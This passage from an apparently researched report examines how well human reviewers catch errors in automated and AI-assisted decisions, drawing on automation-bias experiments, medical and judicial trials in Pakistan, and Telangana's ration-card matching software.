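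He has also replaced some wrongful refusals with wrongful grants, which is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a wrongful grant (460 ÷ 240). It probably does for very poor applicants, though the case is weaker where the budget is fixed.

Skill is also separate from caution. A reviewer with the same d' could demand less evidence before overturning a refusal, and would then correct more errors and undo more right decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold, which in simplified form is:

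threshold = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (harm of overturning a right one ÷ harm of leaving a wrong one)

If leaving a wrong refusal in place and overturning a right one are equally harmful, the reviewer should overturn a refusal only when the evidence in the file is at least 11.5 times (9,200 ÷ 800) as likely for a wrong refusal as for a right one. If leaving a wrong refusal in place is nine times as harmful, this threshold falls to about 1.3. A reviewer with the same skill would then correct about 510 wrong refusals and overturn about 2,000 right ones. Until a ministry decides how to weigh the two harms, it cannot tell its reviewers whether they overturn too many refusals or too few.

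### Base rates and time

The same reviewer's results look very different depending on how often the software is wrong.

| Wrong refusals in 10,000 | Errors corrected | Right refusals undone | Share of overrides that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 490 | 11% |
| 800 | 240 | 460 | 34% |
| 3,000 | 900 | 350 | 72% |

His review reduces the total number of mistakes only if more than one refusal in seven is wrong. If the software is better than that, most of his overrides will be mistakes, and a manager who audits them may tell him to stop. That could be sensible if a wrongful approval does as much harm as a wrongful refusal, but the 60 households whose refusals he had corrected would then stay refused.

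Time pressure lowers d' itself. If haste halves it to about 0.56 and the reviewer still overturns 5 per cent of right refusals (460 of them), he corrects about 111 errors instead of 240. There is little direct evidence on how fast detection falls as review time shrinks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their minds are busy with other things. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of effort directly, but its reviewer was an AI model checking financial summaries with planted errors. The model caught none of the errors without looking up the original accounts, 32 per cent with one look-up, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may not improve at the same rate.

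A d' of about 1.1 is realistic for human experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, which also gives a d' of about 1.1. Bigger errors were easier to spot, with experts catching 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. But they changed their own ratings afterwards in only 17 per cent of cases where the AI was right and 21 per cent where it was wrong. An office that counted only changed decisions would have seen little sign that its experts had noticed the errors.

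### Deferring to software, or to a stereotype

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists have documented it in aviation and health care. The usual explanations are that people believe the machine is better than they are, and that checking is hard work.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether it carries over to government in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, using three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that consultants had. All read that it was 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score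 never had the worst written evaluation, so everyone had to choose which evidence to believe.

Most participants overrode the score. Across the first two experiments, with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 10.5 per cent followed the consultants', a difference that chance could easily produce. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, only 4.8 per cent followed the algorithm, against 8.6 per cent for the consultants. This is good evidence against the idea that people obey software blindly, but weaker evidence that they will catch errors in practice, because the researchers printed the contradicting evidence beside the score in plain words. The official with the widow's file sees "income above threshold" and would have to find the contradicting evidence himself.

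The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, 12.3 per cent of participants of Dutch descent let her go, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a typically Dutch surname. The effect was no stronger for algorithmic advice than for human advice. It is also statistically fragile, because it reaches the usual threshold for significance only in a one-sided test.

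The civil servants did the opposite, letting the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go in 5.0 per cent of cases and the Dutch one in 8.3 per cent. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that took nationality into account to select families for fraud checks. Employees then checked the flagged cases by hand, and according to the data protection authority their investigations were discriminatory too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal taught civil servants to watch for bias, but they also consider that respondents on a government-linked survey panel may have known which answer looked better.

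There is evidence of selective adherence in real courts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 study of Kentucky, which made risk scores compulsory in pretrial decisions in 2011. Judges there were more likely to override low scores for black defendants than similar scores for white defendants. A reviewer who does this can have a respectable d' overall and still correct few of the errors that harm one group.

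### Overriding often, but not where it matters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test with professionals, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. This is the same study in which participants put their companies' interests ahead of fairness. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a loan repayment game, then trained models on the results to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one left them out. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the models or with none. The researchers paid them according to how a chosen applicant had actually performed.

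The researchers told participants whether their model was generic or fair, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This information made no difference to how closely participants followed the model's advice. Participants' choices shifted against women and Italians when they used the generic model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

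Yet even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and as a group they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The professionals overrode discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice.

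The study also gives some reassurance about selective adherence, because participants' own preferences for men or for their compatriots affected their choices about as much with a model as without one.

### When the evidence is hard to read

Doctors who read scans have a task closer to the welfare reviewer's, because the evidence that contradicts the software is there but takes effort to see. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a much-cited experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

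| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary clinics. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated and erred far more often than real ones do, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

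Deference is also hard to measure because a reviewer who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated the two in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study of 260 consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The AI generated diagnoses in every consultation but showed them to the doctors in only some. When it was wrong, doctors who could see its diagnosis agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time, while those who could not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8 per cent of the time. The 17-point gap is the better estimate of deference, but it was not statistically significant in so small a study. The AI also helped the doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations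 with it and 62.3 per cent without it. One of the authors works for the company that makes the AI.

A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a case. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71 per cent without prompts to 39 per cent with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that eye-tracking showed the readers looking less closely at those cases. The widow's refusal was on a list with nothing to set it apart, and a clerk used to flags may treat an unflagged file as already cleared by the software.

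Wrong advice does little harm when it is rare and the reviewers are skilled. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting its error caused harm, strictly defined, in 12 of them. Most welfare databases have a higher error rate than this AI did.

### Trained doctors in Pakistan

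The most relevant trial for language models comes from Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors from several medical institutions who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 doctors chosen at random, and left the recommendations unaltered for the other 22.

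Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers for the quality of the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 18.3 points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

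Only three of the treatment group's six cases contained an error. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the average score on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. These doctors were far better placed to catch errors than the official in the widow's case. They had 12.5 minutes a case, professional expertise, recent training in exactly this problem, and no duty to use the software.

The trial cannot show that the training was useless because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so the gap measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, not with no advice. The trial used ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a doctor who has seen fifty good answers in a row may well be less ready to catch a bad one.

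### Whether people and software do better together

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people or AI alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

Their update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 420 almost entirely different papers and finds the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the authors ran only small checks. The experiments also vary so much that the average poorly predicts the result in any one office. The update covers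 only generative AI, so the 2024 figures are a better guide to the database matches and simple statistical models that most benefit programmes use.

The average hides a large difference, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites from the 2024 analysis. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses were in decision-making, while creative tasks showed gains. It also notes that the most recent studies in the 2024 analysis, from 2022 and 2023, showed no clear overall loss or gain, so the loss is not inevitable.

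A reviewer therefore needs some advantage over the software. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had none, because they had no information about applicants that was unavailable to the generic model. A benefits official can gain an advantage by looking beyond the system. Even a phone call to the employer could make him more accurate than the matching software on the cases it gets wrong. The experiments suggest that he will add little if he has only the software's own summary.

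How hard an output is to check probably matters as much. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. But in a trial of open-ended diagnosis with 50 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez, who reviews both trials, suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Neither trial tested this explanation. If it is right, a screen showing the two matched records side by side would help the widow more than a paragraph explaining why the software refused her.

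### What improves detection

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation, but this is a correlation across studies, and people can perform better on average while getting worse at detecting errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

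References can make reviewers more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. When the model's answer came with a source that supported it, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent, but doctors who had been right rejected incorrect advice only 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. If rejecting bad advice counts as a hit and rejecting good advice as a false alarm, d', a measure of how well the doctors told the two apart, fell from about 1.0 to about 0.35. This calculation is rough because the two shares come from different cases, but it suggests that the references made doctors more willing to agree and worse at telling when they should.

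Warning reviewers about particular cases looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors were also shown the model's benchmark accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models. According to the trial's abstract, these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is only one trial, and it tested the cues only in combination. The method also needs a second source that can detect the error. A benefits office might use another database for this, but the check would miss a wrong date of birth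 that both databases had copied.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output should protect a reviewer from being swayed by it, but the direct evidence is limited. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but the doctors working with AI were not reliably better than the AI alone. Judging every case first also takes reviewers as much time as working without the software. They may do it anyway. In the workshops that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports, most participants who had to oversee an AI grader began by regrading all of the tests themselves. Later they proposed concentrating on suspicious cases, such as students whom the AI had failed by giving too few points. An office could have reviewers judge only a random sample of cases before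 seeing the output, and otherwise start with refusals that fall just short of the cut-off.

Seeded errors, which managers plant among real cases, are the best available way to measure detection. They plausibly also keep reviewers alert, but that is less well supported. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. An inspector who plants fifty wrong refusals should therefore also plant correct refusals that look odd, such as one based on a real salary recorded under a misspelled name. Fifty errors also give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. If he catches 15, his measured rate is 30 per cent, but his true rate could easily be anywhere from about 18 to 43 per cent.

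There is little direct evidence that training helps reviewers catch wrong outputs. Experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better than inexperienced ones, but they had spent years reading mammograms, so this doesn't show that a 20-hour course would help. No trial described here compared trained and untrained reviewers on the same planted errors. Pakistan has also hosted a trial with judges, whose work is closer than a doctor's to that of a benefits official.

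Reviewers may also lose skill as they use the software. Sánchez reports that experienced doctors at four Polish clinics, when working without AI, found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so other changes could explain the drop. If the effect is real, reviewers in an office that lets software handle its easy cases for a few years may become less able to judge the hard ones.

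Even a good reviewer cannot detect some failures by looking at one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis before anyone independent had evaluated it. According to Sánchez, an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could not work out either figure because they saw the alerts patient by patient.

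### Oversight raises trust anyway

People are more willing to use software when a person can change its output, even if the changes make it worse. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this in 2021 with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, and summarise the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students read short profiles of other people and predicted how those people had done in a mathematics test. They could take estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers chose human estimates that were almost identical to the model's.

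When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66 per cent preferred the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points, and they were more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them less when they did. They also adjusted the model's estimates less often than nearly identical human ones. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this form of automation bias. It may have appeared here because the students had no written evaluation beside the estimate to contradict it.

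This was one experiment with students on a low-stakes task, and it measured the trust of the people making the decision, not of those subject to it. Still, it shows that confidence in a supervised system can rise while its accuracy falls. That gives officials a reason to adopt weak software once a reviewer is in place, a danger Ben Green raised after surveying 41 oversight policies. A household that the software has refused may also see less point in paying for the bus to the district office if it hears that an official has already reviewed its case, even if the official had 72 seconds and changed nothing.

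## Officials and judges who review AI output in under-resourced offices

An official who overrides software at work may have to find evidence, write down reasons and answer for the result, while a participant in an experiment risks losing a small payment at most. In the Indian state of Telangana, officials had to justify any departure from a database match that helped decide who got subsidized food. In Pakistan, trial judges received a language model that they could use or ignore, and researchers measured what the judges did with it.

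### How Telangana matched a rickshaw puller to a car

Telangana's food security cards let poor families buy subsidised grain. A family qualifies if it earns less than 150,000 rupees (about $1,800) a year in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in towns, and has no four-wheeled vehicle, no member with a regular job and no business such as a shop or rice mill. Officials used to check this through home visits and documents. In 2016 the state began giving them Samagra Vedika, software from Posidex Technologies originally built for the police in Hyderabad, the state capital. By 2018 most of the state's welfare schemes were using it, according to the Pulitzer Center investigation *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024).

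Samagra Vedika draws on up to 30 government databases, which record names and addresses in very different ways. It therefore compares records in pairs, a form of database matching that Amnesty International calls entity resolution. If a record is close enough to the applicant's and shows a car, a job or a business, the software tags the family as ineligible.

One simple way to measure how similar two names are is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words in the two names. "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" share two words out of three and score 0.67. "Mohd Anwar" and "Mohammed Anwar" could easily be the same man, but they share only one of three and score 0.33. A threshold low enough to match the second pair also matches the first. Samagra Vedika's method is more elaborate and uses machine learning, but it faces the same trade-off. The state has said that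 the software "never misses the right match", but software tuned to achieve that will tend to accept more wrong matches.

Software wrongly matched Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw in Hyderabad, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Officials had cancelled the food card of Syed Ali's wife, Bismillah Bee, in 2016 and left her renewal application undecided for four years. In 2021, while her husband was ill with cancer, they rejected it because the family supposedly owned a four-wheeler. She lived with twelve relatives in three rooms. The card would have let the couple buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees.

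The rules still required physical verification and allowed officials to override the software's finding if they gave reasons and evidence, but Bee says nobody visited her. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. The officials agreed that the software had made a mistake, but refused her again because they said her family earned too much. Pulitzer Center reports that this was also untrue. She was still waiting for a card in January 2024.

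Maher Bee, another Hyderabad resident, applied in 2018 and was refused in 2021, also for owning a four-wheeler. Polio had paralysed her husband's left leg, and he could not drive. She went to the state's High Court, which found in November 2023 that she was eligible. According to The Reporters' Collective, which investigated the case, the court found two petitioners eligible, but both had to wait for food rations until the state next issued new cards.

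### What the re-check of cancelled cards measured

From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards without notice. S.Q. Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in court. On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, the Supreme Court of India directed the state to verify in the field all the cards it had cancelled under 2016 central government directives. The court also told the state's most senior civil servant to report what field checks, if any, had come before the cancellations. The order refers to 1.9 million cancelled cards and does not mention the software.

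The published results cover only the 491,899 households that applied for the re-check, about a quarter of those whose cards were cancelled. By July 2022, officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471.

15,471 ÷ 205,734 = 7.5%

The Pulitzer Center concludes that the state wrongly rejected at least 7.5 per cent of the cards. The re-check doesn't support "at least" or give an error rate for all 1.9 million cards.

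Families chose whether to apply for the re-check, and those that had bought a car had little reason to, so the rate among applicants may be higher than among all cancelled cards. But the poorest families may have been the least likely to hear about the re-check or to reach an office. The software cannot have caused every cancellation, because the count starts in 2014, two years before welfare officials had the software. States also cancel cards for ordinary reasons, such as a family moving away. Finally, a family may have been richer or poorer when it lost its card than when it was visited in 2022.

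The administration that had cancelled the cards also re-checked the cancellations. If officials treated other applicants as they treated Bismillah Bee, admitting the mistake about the car and then finding another ground for refusal, they would have counted some false matches as correct cancellations. The possible total of false matches therefore spans a wide range.

| Assumption | Wrongly cancelled cards | Share of 1.9 million |
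|---|---|---|
| Only the cards approved by July 2022 | 15,471 | 0.8% |
| 7.5% of everyone who applied | about 37,000 | 1.9% |
| 7.5% of all cancelled cards | about 143,000 | 7.5% |

Even the lowest figure matters. Telangana's cards now cover an average of 3.2 people each, so 15,471 cards would feed about 50,000 people.

The pace of the re-check also raises doubts about its quality. Officials processed about 3,000 applications per working day in the three months after the order. If one person can visit ten households a day, this would have taken about 300 people working full time. The state may have assigned that many people, or officials may have done some of the field verification without visiting the households.

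### The state's defence and the later use of the software

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, told the reporters that the old home visits had led to corruption and that several departments had tested the software and found it very accurate. The state had earlier said that the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and that most of these errors had been corrected. If that rate applied to the cancelled cards, up to 95,000 of them could have involved such errors before corrections.

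In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), Ranjan said that the software filtered out up to 95 per cent of spurious applications, up from 84 per cent. This figure measures inclusion errors, not how many eligible families lost their food. Ranjan also said that the investigation had found only one genuine applicant excluded. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 15,471 approvals by his own state's officials, even if bad matches explain only some of them.

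Masood replied that a million people had applied again after losing their cards, which he took as proof that the technology had failed. That claim is also too strong, because applying again shows only that a family wants the card and hopes to qualify.

The state did have a problem with ineligible claimants. *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, a report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), on a different Telangana scheme, found that 16 per cent of households were receiving pensions although a state household survey showed them to be ineligible. But the auditor reached this figure by comparing databases, and 19 per cent of the households were missing from the survey data. Some of the 16 per cent may therefore also be bad matches or out-of-date records.

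In January 2024, Telangana was still using Samagra Vedika to screen applications for new ration cards, after receiving about two million. It later sent more people into the field. Telangana Today's *Telangana government to issue new ration cards from January 26* (2025) reports a plan for five days of field checks that month. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* says food department teams are to visit applicants at home and look for vehicles and electricity bills, the kind of visit Bismillah Bee had wanted. The central government also flagged 96,240 existing cards in 2025, and according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana minister orders quick action on fake, old ration cards*, the state's food minister told districts to prioritize physical verification. These reports don't show that the state has stopped using the software, but home visits give officials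 evidence they can't get from the databases.

But visits take time. Deccan Chronicle reports that Hanamkonda district had received 32,987 applications and issued 323 new cards, with the rest under review. Each application was checked in its ward, then sent to the head of the district and the state's food commissioner. The backlog eventually shrank. By July 2026 Telangana had 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug*, up from about 9 million cards before the new applications.

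### Why following the software is the safe choice

Officials had to give reasons and evidence to override Samagra Vedika, but the software's tags did not have to meet the same standard. A near match between two names was enough to tag a family as a car owner. An official who disagreed had to show that the family had no car, which is much harder. Bee managed to prove this only by finding out who owned the car.

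The official's own interests point the same way, as the likely consequences of each choice show.

| | Software is right | Software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official follows it | An ineligible family is refused, and the state counts a saving | An eligible family loses its food, and the state still counts a saving |
| Official overrides it | An ineligible family gets a card, and an auditor can trace it to the official | An eligible family keeps its food, and the official has spent hours for no reward |

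Officials can follow the software with almost no effort or risk of blame, but overriding it always takes effort and sometimes exposes them to blame. An official accused of favouring a family, for example, would have to defend a judgment that the database contradicts. Conscientious officials may override the software anyway, but a system that relies on them to do so will correct few errors when offices are busy. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials in Telangana often sided with the software even after families had shown that they were eligible, though it gives no count of overrides.

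The state's incentives reinforce the official's. Posidex advertises that its software can save state governments a few billion rupees a year by finding "leakages", and Telangana at first said that the cancelled cards were fraudulent claims and that removing them had saved large sums. David Nolan, an Amnesty International researcher, told the reporters that a government that has paid for such a system needs to find enough fraud to justify the cost. Such a government therefore has a reason to prefer settings that miss few ineligible families, but these settings also exclude more eligible ones.

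A better rule would require evidence for the refusal. Before cancelling a card because of a car, an official would have to look up the registration, compare the owner's address with the family's and record that they match. If each check took 20 minutes, checking 1.9 million cards would have taken about 330 years of full-time work, or the work of 66 officials for five years. That many staff would be a lot for one district but modest for a state of more than 30 million people. Officials could follow up weak matches with a home visit, and the other cards would need only the desk check.

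### What a very low override rate can reveal

Poland's software for sorting job seekers is an older example of officials who rarely departed from a system's output. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers changed the software's category in fewer than one case in a hundred. This does not show how well they judged, but a low rate does set a ceiling on how many errors they can have corrected:

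share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ share of outputs that are wrong

Advisers who changed one category in a hundred could have corrected all of the software's errors if it put one person in a hundred in the wrong category, but at most a tenth of them if it got one in ten wrong.

Telangana's re-check provides more recent, related field evidence, although it measures reversals under a court order, not overrides in daily work. If 7.5 per cent of a group of refusals were wrong and officials reversed 1 per cent of all the refusals on their own initiative, they would correct at most 13 per cent of the errors. Nobody can make this calculation for Telangana's actual decisions until the state publishes its routine override rate.

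### A language model for Pakistan's judges

Judges have more freedom than Telangana's food officials because they must justify their decisions in law but don't have to explain why they disagreed with software. Pakistan's judges are also short of time. The country has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 8 in Brazil and 22 in the European Union, and its district courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024.

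*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. The average judge decided 115 cases a month and spent 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or roughly 37 minutes per case. That is far more time than a welfare clerk gets, but not much for a contested inheritance or a murder charge.

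The researchers built JudgeGPT with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy. The assistant is based on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which is now several generations old. When a judge types a question, the system searches 129,235 Pakistani judgments and laws by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes the judge can open to check the sources.

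The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups. All took a six-lecture course, but only one of the courses taught judges how to use JudgeGPT.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
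| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

The last two columns compare each group's platform use with that of the control group, which had no access. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of training, because most judges in the targeted group started months earlier and had homework that required AI. But the gap between the two trained groups remains when the researchers compare judges after the same number of weeks. By week 40, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average, against about 20 for those with generic training. Busy officials evidently make little use of a tool if no one shows them how it fits their work.

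However, about 55 per cent of the judges in the control group said that they used GPT or other AI systems in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares a purpose-built assistant and training with whatever these judges were already using. If a court forbids JudgeGPT, its judges may use ordinary chatbots instead.

### More cases resolved, with a large margin of doubt

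Court records in Pakistan count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues could not compare the three groups directly. They used the 487 judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024, and asked whether districts where these judges made up a larger share of the bench resolved more cases that year. Their main estimate is:

extra cases a year = 9,239 × share of the district's judges in this early group

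The median district had a share of about 20 per cent, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,201. This would be a valuable gain for a court system with a long backlog.

There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The formula implies that a district would resolve about 32 per cent more cases if every judge had JudgeGPT and the training, which is a lot for a tool that judges opened about one and a half times a week. Pakistan's trial courts also closed about 50 per cent more cases in 2024 than in 2023, so something much bigger than JudgeGPT was affecting them. The comparison can account for a national rise, but it would be misleading if that rise happened to be larger in districts with more judges who had the tool and the training. Finally, a summary table in the paper lists the share of trained judges per district with a mean of 1.68 and a maximum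 of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be only a mistake in the table, but the result depends on that variable.

The quality of judgments, as measured by appeals, did not fall. Appeals averaged 19 per 1,000 resolved cases and were less common in districts with more trained judges, though the decrease was tiny and not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. Appealing also takes money and patience, so the appeal rate may miss wrong judgments against poor litigants. The rate at which higher courts reverse judgments would be a better measure, but Mehmood and colleagues expect reversals to take several years to become visible.

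They also had a language model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. It preferred the later judgment in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 per cent for the control group. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 pairs agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 per cent). But the model and the lawyers were rating clarity, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning on the page, so a well-written judgment could score highly even if the judge had believed the wrong witness.

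### What targeted training changed

The targeted training changed both how often judges used JudgeGPT and what they used it for. On average, about 40 per cent of a judge's conversations with JudgeGPT were open legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. The lecturers had warned that such questions are especially likely to produce invented answers. Judges with targeted training asked fewer of them than judges who had only the generic course, and more often used JudgeGPT to improve or summarise text.

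This probably makes oversight easier, even if the judges became no better at spotting errors. A judge who asks for better grammar in her own order can see whether the meaning has changed because she knows what she meant, but to check an answer to an open question about a law she does not know, she has to look it up elsewhere. When judges have 37 minutes for each case, steering them away from outputs that take long to verify may do more good than urging them to verify everything.

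Even after training, judges used JudgeGPT for risky tasks. In about a fifth of prompts, they asked it to assess what the right decision would be, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. One judge described a smuggling case and asked whether the accused should get bail. If the judge adopts the answer, the accused's liberty depends on how carefully the judge checks it.

### Whether the judges caught errors

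The trial did not measure whether judges caught JudgeGPT's errors. The researchers planted no false citations or wrong summaries, and they had no standard recommendation against which to count overrides. The platform recorded logins and conversations, which show what judges asked but not whether they opened a source and found that it did not support the answer. The course instructed judges to verify everything, and Pakistan's Supreme Court has said that they must check the references JudgeGPT produces, but it is unknown whether they do.

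The productivity result gives some reason for concern. Judges with JudgeGPT reported spending about as many hours on legal research as the control group. If they also resolved 32 per cent more cases, as the district estimate implies, their time for research and writing would fall from about 37 minutes per case to 28. They may have saved those nine minutes on typing and formatting, which would be harmless, but they may also have spent less time reading the file.

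Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent, based on the salaries of the extra judges who would otherwise be needed to resolve the same number of cases. Wrongly decided cases count towards this saving as much as correct ones, just as wrongly cancelled food cards counted towards savings in Telangana.

A follow-up test would be fairly cheap because Pakistan already has two randomly assigned groups of judges with the same tool and different training. The academy could give both groups the same JudgeGPT answers, some with planted false citations, and count how many false and genuine citations the judges reject. Ten answers per judge would yield 1,800 checks from the smaller group. Comparing the groups would show whether the course taught judges to catch errors or only to use the tool more.

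## Appeals that people without digital access can use

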